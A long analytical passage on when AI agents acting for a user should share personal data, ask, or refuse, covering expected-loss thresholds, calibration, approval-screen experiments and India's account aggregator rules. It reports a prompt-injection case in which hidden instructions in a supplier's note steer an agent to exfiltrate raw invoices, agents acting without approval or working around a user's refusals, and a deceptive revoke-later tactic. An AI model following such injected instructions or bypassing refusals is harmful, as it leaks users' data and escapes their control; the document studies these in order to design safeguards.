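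If the agent cannot ask, it should share when p is above L/(L + B), which is about 0.71 with these numbers. The range of p in which asking is best shrinks as interruptions become more burdensome, and here it would vanish if c nearly tripled.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives the threshold for acting or not acting, and describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that could also ask the user. LookOut read incoming email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If the user ignored the question, LookOut disappeared.

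The benefit of asking is an example of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what happens next. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds that an answer can change the agent's authority as well as its beliefs. Even if an agent is almost certain that Meera would say yes, asking her can give it permission to act.

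Meera's agent may also be able to find the answer without asking her, for example by checking whether she has refused a similar request before. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information before it asks. In one example, the agent asks at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

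### What an interruption is worth

Ting Yan's study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives a rough measure of c, the burden of one prompt. Participants who had to approve each of an agent's 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them in total, or about eight seconds per action. Setting L, the harm from a wrongful share, at 10c therefore treats that harm as equal to about 80 seconds of prompts. That may be right for an analytics cookie, but it is far too low for bank records.

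Suppose Meera would give up nearly an hour to stop a lender from watching her account for a year against her wishes, and half that to avoid wrongly losing this loan, since she could apply elsewhere. Then L is about 400c and B about 200c. The agent should share the twelve months and the monthly refreshes only if p is above 0.9975, and refuse only if p is below 0.005. If her past clicks suggest that p is 0.8, the expected loss is 80c from sharing, 160c from refusing and c from asking, so the agent should ask. The eight-second estimate of c leaves out the break in her concentration and the effect of each prompt on her attention to the next, but c would have to be about 80 times larger to change the result.

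The agent can, however, offer the single six-month copy without asking her, because her instruction to send what the loan needs already covers it.

If the agent cannot reach Meera before the deadline, under the formula it would release a year of records that she never authorised it to release, because sharing now has the smaller expected loss, at 80c against 160c. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating authorisation as a hard limit. In their model, the agent keeps a record of verified permissions separate from its beliefs about what the user wants. It may not act without permission, however large the expected benefit, but it may ask when it does not know whether it has permission.

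Because of this limit, a user will sometimes miss a loan she would have wanted. It is still the better rule, because the case for sharing rests on estimates made by a company that may gain from the release. Meera can also avoid the problem by telling the agent in advance what to do if it cannot reach her.

### From error rates to errors

Wu and colleagues tested a predictor that was wrong on 15.2% of 2,319 refused requests and 14.8% of 5,244 allowed ones. It would have wrongly shared in about 352 cases and wrongly refused in about 776.

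If the agent decided only the 25.9% of questions it was most confident about, at 94.4% accuracy, it would make about 110 errors and leave about 5,600 questions for the users. The table shows the total loss from each policy when L = 10c and B = 4c, assuming for now that users answer every question correctly.

| Policy | Errors | Questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide everything | 352 wrongful shares, 776 wrongful refusals | 0 | about 6,600c |
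| Decide the most confident 25.9% | about 110 | about 5,600 | 6,000c to 6,700c |
| Ask every time | 0 | 7,563 | about 7,600c |

The cost of the middle policy is a range because we can't tell from the published figures how many of the 110 errors were wrongful shares. At these prices, the three policies differ little in cost. If a wrongful share costs 40c instead, letting the agent decide everything costs about 17,200c, more than twice as much as asking every time. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether an agent should use it.

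Each of the 181 participants made about 42 decisions. With full automation, each would have about two wrongful shares and four wrongful refusals. With the cautious policy, most would have one error or none, but would have to answer 31 questions.

A single confidence cutoff for both decisions is also wasteful. With L = 10c and B = 4c, the agent needs to be 90% sure before it shares but only 75% sure before it refuses, so it could safely refuse more requests without asking. Wu and colleagues tuned one part of their predictor to make the two error rates equal, which suits few users. They suggest setting separate thresholds for different users and subjects, and leaving out types of data that people disagree about widely.

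### Whether the agent's confidence is reliable

The rule works only if p is calibrated, so that users agree to about 90% of the requests to which the predictor assigns a 90% chance, for example. Suppose the agent puts p at 0.92 when the true figure is 0.8. With L = 10c, it calculates an expected loss of 0.8c from sharing and goes ahead, but the true expected loss is 2c, so it should have asked.

In Wu and colleagues' test, a language model reported its own confidence, and a cutoff of 0.91 gave the 94.4% result. The model looks well calibrated on average, but that average combines approvals with refusals and easy types of data with hard ones. Over all its decisions, the model wrongly withheld 87.5% of the payment details that people were willing to share. Designers should check calibration separately for each type of data and for users who often refuse.

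Sending doubtful cases to the user does not catch confident mistakes. Yan built a classifier that sorted software tools by what they can do, such as deleting files or spending money, so that a user could forbid a whole category. It failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. When Yan sent low-confidence cases to the user, the miss rate fell only to 11%, while unnecessary stops rose from 4% to 7%. The classifier's reported confidence was low for only three of the 120 tools.

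An agent also learns little from the requests it decides alone. Tang and colleagues point out that a system that stays silent cannot observe whether the user wanted help. Similarly, if Meera's agent refuses a discount scheme that she would have joined, she may never hear of it, and the agent will count the refusal as a success. One remedy is for the agent to occasionally ask her about a request it was confident enough to decide alone, and to record how often she disagrees. It should ask before sharing any data, because wrongly sharing data cannot be undone.

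### Small releases that add up

An agent using the formula can approve every step of a disclosure that it would reject as a whole. Suppose it treats each monthly refresh as a new request and puts the harm of a wrongful one at only 2c. At p = 0.8, the expected harm of sharing is 0.4c, so the agent never asks. But if it guesses wrong about the first refresh, it is probably wrong about all twelve, and together they give the lender the year-long view of Meera's account, a harm she puts at 400c. The agent should assess the whole series and ask once, at the start.

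The steps can also be of different kinds. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted and the file's name looks normal, so an ordinary approval prompt would show the user nothing wrong.

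One proposed remedy is a monitor that records where each file came from, without relying on the agent's reports. Before a release, it classes the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software blocked actions classed as violations or unknown, the share of test runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Treating missing evidence as unknown also makes sense for consent, because an agent that has lost track of what data a lender already holds cannot judge how much more the next release would reveal.

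### How people answer

Asking people doesn't always produce the right answer, although the analysis so far has assumed that it does, at cost c. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

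In Yan's study, letting users set their own rules did not stop them from approving actions they hadn't requested. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only the actions that a model flagged, and a third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about.

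In the group with rules, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action and 46% in the group with a model. Reading the user's recent bank transactions went ahead for 17 of the 35 people with rules and 12 of the 34 who had to approve every action. Yan assigned some late recruits to the rules group without randomising, so the exact gap is uncertain. People with rules may also have been less careful because they had already set them, although the study did not test this. Either way, an "ask" rule postpones the decision and protects the user only if they think before answering.

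Better approval screens help. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests, half of which broke the user's stated restriction.

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
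| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The advantage of the last screen over the full log could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the violations, and they rejected more legitimate requests than people who saw the short description.

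These error rates raise the cost of asking Meera. If she made mistakes as often as the people who saw the short description, asking about the lender's full request would cost about 58c, including the effect of her possible wrong answers. With the best screen it would cost about 44c, even though that screen takes twice as long to read. These figures are only illustrative, because half the requests in the experiment were violations. Asking still costs less than the 80c for sharing, but the difference is much smaller than before, and a designer has to put effort into the question to get the benefit of asking.

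### Designs that ask selectively

Commercial agents have mostly offered a choice between constant prompts and none. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted the user constantly. Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had an optional automatic reviewer, but users could turn it on only for all tools in a session or for none. The products may have changed since those tests.

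As a middle course, Freiberger proposes a Privacy Guardian Agent that would start from a short self-assessment of how much the user knows and cares about privacy, then adjust to a record of the user's behaviour stored on their own device. One user's agent might accept analytics cookies on news sites, while another's would reject all third-party tracking. For each request, the agent would compare the site's privacy policy with the user's profile and cite the passages it relied on. If the policy was vague or the risk high, it would ask the user and explain what was uncertain. It could also recommend a different site when even the minimum consent seemed too risky.

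The proposal is two pages long and untested. Its best feature is that the agent gives a reason with its question, so the user has something to judge. Its weakness is the profile, because general attitudes predicted people's choices poorly in the studies of data sharing. An agent that accepts cookies by itself does more than support decisions, although Freiberger calls it a decision-support tool and not a legal proxy.

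Other designs limit how often or when an agent may ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives the agent a fixed number of questions per session and subtracts a penalty for using the user's attention from the value of the completed task. This limit encourages the agent to save its questions for the requests that matter. Consent requires an exception, because the agent should still ask about genetic data even if it has already used all its questions on cookies.

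Timing matters because an agent that asks late may already have shared the data. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) built a model that places checks at the points in a long task where they save the most time. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The model minimises time and would need an extra term to account for privacy. For example, an agent booking a restaurant should check with the user just before it gives out their address.

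The prompt should also make clear what a "no" covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a practitioner who refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. It recommends letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach, and showing them whether an action can be undone. If Meera refuses to share twelve months of bank records, her agent should not send the lender a tax return that reveals the same income.

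### Defaults for doubtful cases

Sometimes the agent is unsure and the user does not reply. It can then refuse, share less or share once.

After a refusal, the user can still consent later unless the request has a deadline. Refusing is the right default when the agent has no authority to release anything, and LookOut likewise treats silence as a "no". The agent should tell the user what it refused and how to reverse it, or the user won't know about wrongful refusals.

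Sharing less is usually better when the user has authorised the errand and a smaller release might be enough. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is uncertain. If LookOut could not determine a meeting's time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Meera's agent can likewise offer the single six-month copy, and if the lender accepts it, the agent doesn't have to ask her about the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing some details, such as a child's name, with dummy values. That may be harmless in a shopping app, but false details in a loan application could amount to fraud.

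Sharing once appeals to users. For the banking tool in Wu and colleagues' study, participants chose "yes, but ask me next time" for 50.6% of items and "always share" for 24.8%. Sharing once suits a request for repeated access, since it would stop the monthly refreshes. It doesn't limit how long the recipient can use a passport number or twelve months of past statements, because the recipient can keep the first copy. An agent that treats sharing once as a cautious default for all data will make some of its worst mistakes the first time it shares something.

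If the lender insists on more than the six months and Meera does not answer, her agent should not send more, but should ask the lender to extend the deadline. Asking does her no harm and may save the loan.

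## Testing the standards on India's account aggregators

If Meera lives in India, her lender can request her bank records through the account aggregator network, a national system for sharing financial data by consent. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, set out the legal framework in 2016, and the network opened commercially in September 2021. Every consent on the network is a signed record that software can read, so an agent would not have to interpret a forty-page policy, and an outsider could check afterwards what the agent had agreed to. If a standard is hard to apply in this network, it will probably be harder to apply on an ordinary website.

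### Who holds, carries and receives the data

The current rules are in the RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Account Aggregator) Directions* (2025). Under them, an institution that holds financial data, such as Meera's bank, is a "financial information provider". Her lender is a "financial information user", which must be a company that one of India's financial regulators supervises. The account aggregator is a licensed company that obtains the customer's consent and carries the data between the two.

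The aggregator cannot read the data because the data is encrypted when it passes through. M. Rajeshwar Rao, then a deputy governor of the central bank, called this design "data-blind" in his 2021 speech *Regulatory Framework for Account Aggregators*. The directions also forbid an aggregator from keeping the customer's financial information, seeing her account passwords, supporting transactions or running any other business.

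### Meera's request, step by step

ReBIT, a subsidiary of the RBI, writes the technical specifications. Sahamati, the industry's self-regulatory body, explains them in guides such as *Consent Workflow* and *Strategies to boost AA success rates* (2025). Meera's request would go through these steps:

1. The lender sends the aggregator a consent request that states which data it wants, why, and for how long.
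2. Meera moves from the lender's app to the aggregator's screen and registers or logs in. The aggregator asks her bank which accounts she has there, and she links one with a one-time password.
3. The screen shows her the request. She selects the accounts to include and presses "approve" or "reject".
4. If she approves, the aggregator creates and signs a consent artefact, the machine-readable record of what she agreed to, and sends it to her bank.
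5. The bank checks the aggregator's credentials, the validity of the consent, and the dates and use it specifies. It then signs the data and sends them through the aggregator to the lender.
6. Meera can later revoke all or part of the consent, and the aggregator then sends the bank a fresh artefact. The lender gets no further data under the part she revoked, but it still has what it already received.

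The sample artefact for a loan application in Sahamati's *Consent Artefact* requests almost exactly what Meera's lender needs. The table compares the two.

| Field | Sample artefact | Meera's lender |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Identifiers for the customer, the bank and the lender | The same |
| Purpose | A code and the words "To process borrower's loan application" | The loan application, and probably monitoring afterwards |
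| Start and expiry | 20 days apart | A year apart |
| Fetch type | One time | Periodic, once a month |
| Kinds of data | Profile, summary and transactions | The same |
| Period covered | Six months | From a year ago to a year from now |
| Mode | Store | Store |

Another field, "data life", sets how long the lender may keep the data. The mode can also be "view", "query" or "stream", according to documentation from the software vendor Unacores.

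The separate field for kinds of data lets an agent share less in a way that a limit on months does not. If a lender accepted only a profile and a summary, it would not receive the individual transactions, where the names of Meera's sister, flatmate and therapist would appear. Most lenders probably want the transactions to check her income, but an agent could at least ask whether the profile and summary would be enough.

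The directions also require the artefact to include an address that receives a notification every time someone uses the artefact to get data, which would help an agent monitor a lender. The artefact must carry the aggregator's signature but not the customer's, and Sahamati's *FAQ* explains that the bank trusts the aggregator to have authenticated her. The artefact therefore proves that the aggregator says Meera approved, much as a payment mandate signed by an agent's provider depends on the provider's word.

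### Why the aggregator needs no surrogate standard

The aggregator only relays Meera's decisions. It does not consider whether twelve months of records are too many for a small loan, or whether she would regret the monthly refreshes. If she approves a valid request without reading it, the aggregator still creates the artefact. It never has to predict her wishes or judge her interests, so none of medicine's standards for surrogates applies to it.

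This was a deliberate choice. NITI Aayog's *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), a paper from the Indian government's policy think tank, sets out the broader design behind the network. It starts from the premise that individuals are the best judges of the "right" uses of their data. That premise leaves little room for a best-interests standard, under which somebody else would weigh the benefits for them.

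An account aggregator can influence whether a customer consents, because it controls how the request is displayed. ReBIT published standards for aggregators' screens on 30 April 2026, and they bind both aggregators and the companies that request data, as Sahamati's *ReBIT's AA Client Standards* (2026) explains. The accompanying checklist, ReBIT's *NBFC-AA Client Standards Adoption Confirmation Report*, has 101 points. The "approve" and "reject" options must be equally large and visible, and neither may be preselected. The main screen must show the start and expiry dates, the fetch type, the kinds of data, the lender, the purpose, the period covered and the frequency. Customers must tick each account themselves.

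These rules deal with the crudest forms of nudging that cookie banners use. Meera still wouldn't learn that six months would have been enough, because the screen shows what the lender asks for but not what it needs. An agent could add that information without making the decision for her.

### Whether an AI agent may press the button

The directions do not mention software agents. They define a customer as a "person" who has a contract with the aggregator, a term that includes companies and other artificial legal persons. An AI agent is none of these, so it could not be the customer and would have to act for Meera through her account.

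The directions require the customer's "explicit consent" without defining it. The RBI defined the phrase in its 2026 rules on selling financial products. Vinod Kothari Consultants' *FAQs on Advertising* (2026) quotes the definition, which refers to an individual's choice, expressed by a clear affirmative action. The RBI's draft of those rules excluded account aggregators, so the definition is only a guide here. An agent's click is an affirmative action, but whether it expresses Meera's choice depends on what she told the agent beforehand.

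Paragraph 19 of the directions is a bigger obstacle. When the aggregator obtains consent, it must inform the customer of everything the artefact will contain, and of her right to complain. If only the agent sees the screen, the aggregator has informed the agent, not the customer. The agent's maker might reply that section 229 of the Indian Contract Act treats information an agent obtains while doing the principal's business as the principal's own. But that Act was written for human and corporate agents, and a court might not extend the rule to software. It would also be strange if an aggregator could meet its duty to inform customers by informing a program that never passes the information on.

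The rules raise no difficulty for an agent that explains the request and leaves Meera to press the button. If the agent clicks for her, but an hour ago she approved a mandate naming this lender, six months of records and a single copy, she already knows most of what the screen would show her, and the click carries out her choice. The rules arguably allow this, though nobody should rely on that reading without the RBI's agreement. If the agent only predicts that she would say yes, she has neither made the choice nor learned what it involves, so the click is as doubtful here as under the GDPR's rule on explicit consent.

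The security rules require aggregators to authenticate customers with at least two factors. ReBIT's checklist also requires a mobile app to tie itself to the customer's SIM card and device, block remote access, and refuse to run on phones with the manufacturer's restrictions removed. A web app must recognise the customer's browser. These measures are meant to stop fraud, but they would probably also stop an agent on a company's servers from operating Meera's app remotely, even if she had authorised it in detail.

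An agent built into the operating system of Meera's phone might pass every check, because the SIM card, the device and the one-time password would all be hers. The aggregator would record that Meera approved the request, and the bank would have no reason to doubt it. The controls therefore distinguish between agents mainly by where they run, not by whether they have authority, so they could block a fully authorised agent and let through an unauthorised one that runs on the right phone.

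The agent's maker also cannot receive the records through the network unless a financial regulator supervises it. Meera can download her own records if her aggregator offers this, but the data may be decrypted only on her device, and the downloaded file must be masked, watermarked and password-protected. An agent checking the records for her therapist's name before sending them would therefore best run on her phone. Uploading them to the maker's servers would remove much of the protection the network gives her.

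### Questions for a framework on agents

Sahamati's *A Framework For AI Agents in Account Aggregator Ecosystem* announces a design paper from Sahamati Labs on governing AI agents that act on consumers' financial data within the network. The paper is an industry draft for discussion, and Sahamati has invited views on how agents can operate "securely, transparently, and in alignment with consumer consent". The draft does not change the RBI's directions, so agents still have no recognised status in the network.

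Any framework has to settle how an agent identifies itself. A consent artefact names the customer, the bank, the lender and the aggregator, but has no place for an agent. The remedy could be simple, because the directions let the RBI prescribe additional attributes. One new field could identify the agent, and another could record whether Meera or the agent pressed "approve". Without these fields, even honest agents cannot disclose what they are and will appear to be their users.

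It also has to settle who enforces the limits on the agent's authority. The aggregator seems the natural choice. Meera could register a mandate with it while logged in herself, and the aggregator could then compare every request the agent approved with that mandate. The comparison would require no judgment, since the fields match almost one for one. The aggregator would also stay data-blind, because software can check whether "six months" is longer than the mandate allows without reading any bank transactions. This check would also catch an agent that an attacker had taken over, which the agent's own checks might not.

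The hardest question is whether a mandate counts as consent to a request the user has not seen. A reasonable rule would accept a mandate if it is recent and specifies the recipient, the kinds of data, the period, the frequency and the purpose. The agent would refer any other request to the user. This rule would let agents act as delegates but not as surrogates, at least for financial records. It would also save users less time than the makers of agents might hope, because lenders often ask for something the user did not foresee, as Meera's lender did.

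### What the artefact can express

An artefact matches most of an instruction. Each limit in Meera's mandate for the loan, from the six months of statements to the Friday deadline, has a corresponding field. There is no field for the last part of the mandate, "if the lender wants more, ask me". The artefact records what someone agreed to on one occasion, whereas an instruction also covers what to do in cases that have not come up.

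The other standards leave no trace in it at all.

| Standard | What the artefact can express | What an auditor would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The limits on recipient, data, purpose and time | The instruction, with its date |
| Predicted choice | Nothing | The prediction, its confidence and the evidence for it |
| Best interests | Nothing | The agent's reasons and the alternatives it considered |
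| Duty of loyalty | Nothing | Who pays the agent's maker, and for what |

Suppose three borrowers' agents each approve sharing twelve months of records, with monthly refreshes. The first borrower had told her agent to accept those terms. The second had said nothing, but her agent estimated an 80% chance that she would agree. The third borrower's agent decided that a cheaper loan was worth the loss of privacy. Apart from names and dates, the three consent artefacts could be identical. An auditor who had only the artefacts could not tell that the first agent followed instructions and the second took a 20% chance of releasing a year of records against the user's wishes.

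The purpose field records why the lender wants the data ("To process borrower's loan application"), but not why Meera, or anyone acting for her, thought it sensible to hand them over.

The directions require that every electronic artefact can be logged, audited and verified, and ReBIT requires a tamper-proof trail of consent activities. The resulting records are strong evidence of what happened. If Meera's instruction is stored with a reliable date, an auditor can compare it with the artefact to see whether the agent exceeded it. This comparison works only for instructions. For the other standards, the auditor depends on records that the agent's maker keeps, and the maker may have an interest in what those records show.

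Artefacts would still allow a check on lenders. An auditor could, without seeing any customer's finances, compare the periods and frequencies that lenders request for similar loans and identify those that routinely ask for more than their competitors. An agent's maker could do the same with the requests its users receive, and warn Meera that most lenders ask for only six months.

### Whether the agent can bargain

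The lender writes the request, and the customer's main choices are "approve" and "reject". The documented steps don't let the customer make a counter-offer, which IEEE's standard for privacy terms allows. To offer the single six-month copy, an agent has to contact the lender through another channel and persuade it to send a new request.

The agent can also help a little inside the network. Meera must select the accounts to include, so the agent could suggest leaving out a savings account that the lender doesn't need to see. ReBIT also requires separate "approve" and "reject" options for each consent when a company requests several at once. If the lender asked for the initial records in one request and the monthly refreshes in another, Meera could agree to the first and refuse the second. If it combined them in a single periodic request, she would have to accept or reject both. A rule that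 made lenders separate a loan application from later monitoring would help her more than most improvements to the agent.

A more aggressive tactic is partial revocation, in which the agent approves everything, waits for the loan, and then revokes the refreshes before the first one takes place. The bank would already have sent the twelve months of records, since the directions require it to respond in real time, but the lender could not see her account over the coming year. Meera is free to change her mind and revoke, but an agent that approves a request while planning to revoke it deceives the lender. She could also breach the loan agreement if it requires the refreshes. The agent should tell her that she can revoke later, but should not adopt the plan on its own.

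An agent can make a stronger case to a lender by citing outside standards than by reporting only that its user prefers privacy. Sahamati publishes "fair use" templates for common purposes, which set limits such as how long a period the data can cover and how long a consent can last. One template, for customers who want to trade derivatives, reflects securities rules under which a broker may ask for six months of bank statements. India's data protection law also limits a consent to the personal data necessary for the stated purpose. With standards like these, an agent could tell a lender, for example, that its request covers twice the usual period for that purpose.

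Refusing the request need not end the application either. Registration with an aggregator is voluntary, and Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) notes that borrowers have traditionally uploaded bank statements as PDFs. Meera could offer the lender a PDF of her last six months. She would control exactly how much data she shared, but the file would carry no stated purpose, no expiry date and no record of who opened it. It is not obvious that an agent weighing her interests should prefer the PDF, which would release less data than the aggregator but with weaker controls.

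### How well people consent in this network

The network helped lenders make an estimated 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees in the financial year to March 2026. That was 8.4% of lending to individuals and small businesses by value and 11.8% by number of loans, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026). By 30 October 2026, the network had 16 aggregators, 177 institutions that provide data and 1,212 that use it. Customers had given 620 million consents, which led to more than seven billion data shares, as IANS reported in *New fee-sharing, reconciliation rules kick in for India's Account Aggregator network* (2026).

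Those two totals work out to about eleven data shares per consent. The number may vary widely between consents, and a single fetch from several accounts may count more than once. But the average means that most data move without a new decision by the customer. Meera's lender, with one initial copy and twelve refreshes, would be close to the average. A mistaken approval here therefore tends to lead to more than one disclosure, which is a reason to ask the user even when the agent is fairly confident.

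Most people have not used the network. By the end of March 2026, banks and other institutions had enabled 2.88 billion accounts for sharing, and customers had linked 284.6 million of them, just under 10%, according to India's Department of Financial Services. Linked accounts had risen to 338 million by October, the Free Press Journal's *RBI To Make Account Aggregators Interoperable, Allow CAS Bank Deposits* reports. Divya Natarajan, writing for the Indian think tank IMPRI, describes the consent screens as intimidating for first-time users and largely in English. ReBIT's new standards require support for several languages but leave reading the terms aloud optional.

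Growth may speed up because customers will be able to reach all their accounts through any one aggregator, whereas each aggregator used to reach only some institutions. The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, announced the change in October (The New Indian Express' *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026)). The deadline was originally the end of December, but Business Standard's *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026) reports that it was brought forward by a month. The change is convenient for an agent, because Meera could register one mandate with one aggregator, but a single mistaken or hijacked approval could also expose more of her finances.

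There is little evidence on whether customers understand what they approve. In 2021, Tripti Jain's *Tech Tools to Facilitate and Manage Consent* assessed the network against six principles drawn from feminist work on sexual consent. It concluded that aggregators were a notable improvement on existing ways of obtaining consent but still had many weaknesses, often because their supporters expected them to work without changes in the surrounding law and institutions. The study rests on documents and interviews with eleven people, most of whom had helped to design, build or promote such systems. No ordinary borrowers took part and the network had not yet opened commercially, so the study is useful as an analysis of the design but could not measure how people behave on the consent screen.

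A more pointed criticism came from a managing director of State Bank of India, one of the network's most active members. On 10 December 2025 Ashwini Kumar Tewari told a conference in Mumbai that most customers skip the small print and that many agree to terms they have not understood (Outlook Business' *SBI MD Flags Concerns on Account Aggregator's Single Consent Mechanism* (2025)). NewsDrum's *SBI MD flags concerns on Account Aggregator's single consent mechanism* reports that Tewari also objected to the use of a single consent for all financial products.

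The second objection still has some force, because a vague purpose can have nearly the same effect as a single consent for everything. This is true even though every artefact names a purpose and the directions forbid the recipient to use the data except as the artefact specifies. Sahamati (2023) told India's securities regulator that the purpose code for monitoring accounts was not clearly distinct from the other codes for recurring access, such as the one for wealth advice. It asked for standard templates to ensure fair use of the code for selling customers further products, and for limits on the kinds of data and the frequency of access under the monitoring code. A lender with permission to "monitor" Meera's account could plausibly use that permission to decide when to offer her a credit card.

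Sahamati replied to Tewari two days later in its *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025). It welcomed the remarks, pointed to its fair use guidelines and code of conduct, and promised to discuss additional guardrails with its members. It did not dispute that customers fail to read the terms, and it gave no figures on how many understand them. ReBIT's standards for consent screens followed in April 2026. They address part of the criticism by putting the purpose, period and frequency on the first screen, which leaves customers less fine print to read. It is still unknown whether people read that screen any more carefully.

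Some customers also get help from people with a stake in whether they consent. Sahamati notes that branch staff or relationship managers assist customers who are new to digital services. In its advice to companies on raising completion rates, it recommends adoption incentives for sales teams. A helper who earns a bonus when the process succeeds is unlikely to tell a borrower that six months of records might be enough. A well-designed agent could be better than that helper, provided its maker has no similar bonus.

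The directions require aggregators to give customers a record of their consents and of the companies that received their data. This record is unusually good training material for an agent that learns from its user's history, because it includes the exact terms of every past decision. But if Tewari is right about how people approve requests, the record has the same flaw as any other history of unread approvals, and its precision would make the agent's predictions look better founded than they are.

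### The United States and Australia

American law goes further than India's in recognising that someone else may act for the customer. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement this right. Under the rule, a company that wants the data must disclose the main terms to the consumer and obtain the consumer's signed, express consent. It may collect only what is reasonably necessary for the service the consumer requested, and it needs a new authorisation every year to keep collecting.

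Under that rule, the company behind Meera's agent could become an authorised third party and collect her records. The rule does not expressly allow the agent to then sign a further authorisation for a lender in her name. The bureau reopened the matter in August 2025 and asked whether "representative" should cover only those who owe the consumer fiduciary duties. If it adopted that reading, a company would have to accept a duty of loyalty before it could request data for its users. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rule until it finished reconsidering it.

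Australia's Consumer Data Right is closer to the Indian system. A government-accredited company must ask the consumer for a consent that is voluntary, express, informed, specific as to purpose, limited in time and easy to withdraw, and it may not collect more data than the service reasonably needs. An account holder can authorise a "secondary user" to share data from the account, and a business can nominate a representative to share its data, but both must be human adults, so an AI agent cannot fill either role.

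In 2024 the Australian parliament also created a legal basis for "action initiation", under which a consumer could authorise an accredited company to act for them, for example by making a payment or switching providers. Each type of action needs a ministerial declaration and detailed rules before anyone can use it. Under the law, the accredited company is responsible whatever software it uses, and it must act efficiently, honestly and fairly when it initiates an action. This is a weaker duty than loyalty, because a company can treat Meera fairly and still prefer the lender that pays it a commission.

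## Consent managers and the duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty requires anyone who decides on another person's behalf to serve that person alone. It would stop the company behind Meera's agent from favouring a lender that pays it a commission, which Australia's fairness rule would not do. Indian law imposes this duty on one kind of intermediary, the consent manager.

### What loyalty requires

Someone who owes a duty of loyalty, such as a trustee, lawyer or company director, is called a fiduciary. A fiduciary must avoid conflicts between the principal's interests and anyone else's, and may not profit from the role without the principal's informed consent. Courts apply these rules strictly. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease for a child and renewed it for himself after the landlord refused to renew it for the child. The court still made him hand over the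 lease and its profits.

The duty of loyalty is strict for a practical reason. If a judge had to work out whether a private interest had influenced each decision, the main witness would usually be the trustee who made it.

Substituted judgment and best interests are standards for what a decider should aim for. The duty of loyalty requires the decider to act on the principal's behalf, but it doesn't settle how to weigh her wishes against her interests. An agent that follows Meera's reflective choice might refuse the lender's monthly refreshes, while one that follows her interests might accept them. If neither agent's maker gains from the choice, both may be loyal. If a maker earns an undisclosed commission on the loan, it breaches the duty by having its agent accept, even if accepting is a sensible choice for Meera.

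Loyalty removes one cause of bad answers, but a designer needs another standard to decide which of the remaining answers the agent should give the lender. A loyal agent can also act incompetently, which the law treats separately, as a breach of the duty of care.

### India's rules for consent managers

Section 6 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (India Code, 2023) lets people give, manage, review or withdraw consent through a consent manager. The manager is "accountable to the Data Principal", the person the data is about, and must act on her behalf. In *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, Rijo (2026) contrasts these managers with Europe's consent management platforms, which collect visitors' choices for the websites that install them.

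The Act confusingly calls any company that decides why and how to process personal data a "Data Fiduciary", including Meera's lender. The lender has duties concerning notice, security and erasure, but no general duty to put her interests before its own. The consent manager does have that duty, which makes it a fiduciary in the traditional sense.

Its obligations are in Part B of the First Schedule to the 2025 rules, which DPDP Wiki's *First Schedule* (2025) reproduces. Four of them matter most for AI agents:

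- Loyalty: the manager must "act in a fiduciary capacity" towards the person whose data is at stake.
- Conflicts of interest: it must avoid conflicts with the companies that use the data. It must also ensure that its own directors and senior managers create none, for example by holding a job or a financial interest in such a company.
- Blindness: it must not be able to read the personal data that people share through it.
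- No sub-contracting: it may not sub-contract or assign the performance of any of its obligations.

The schedule requires the manager's articles of association to contain the bar on conflicts of interest, and the manager cannot amend that provision without approval from the regulator, the Data Protection Board. The manager must also publish the name of everyone who holds more than 2% of its shares, and the Board must approve any change of control. A subsidiary of a large advertising company would probably struggle to meet these conditions.

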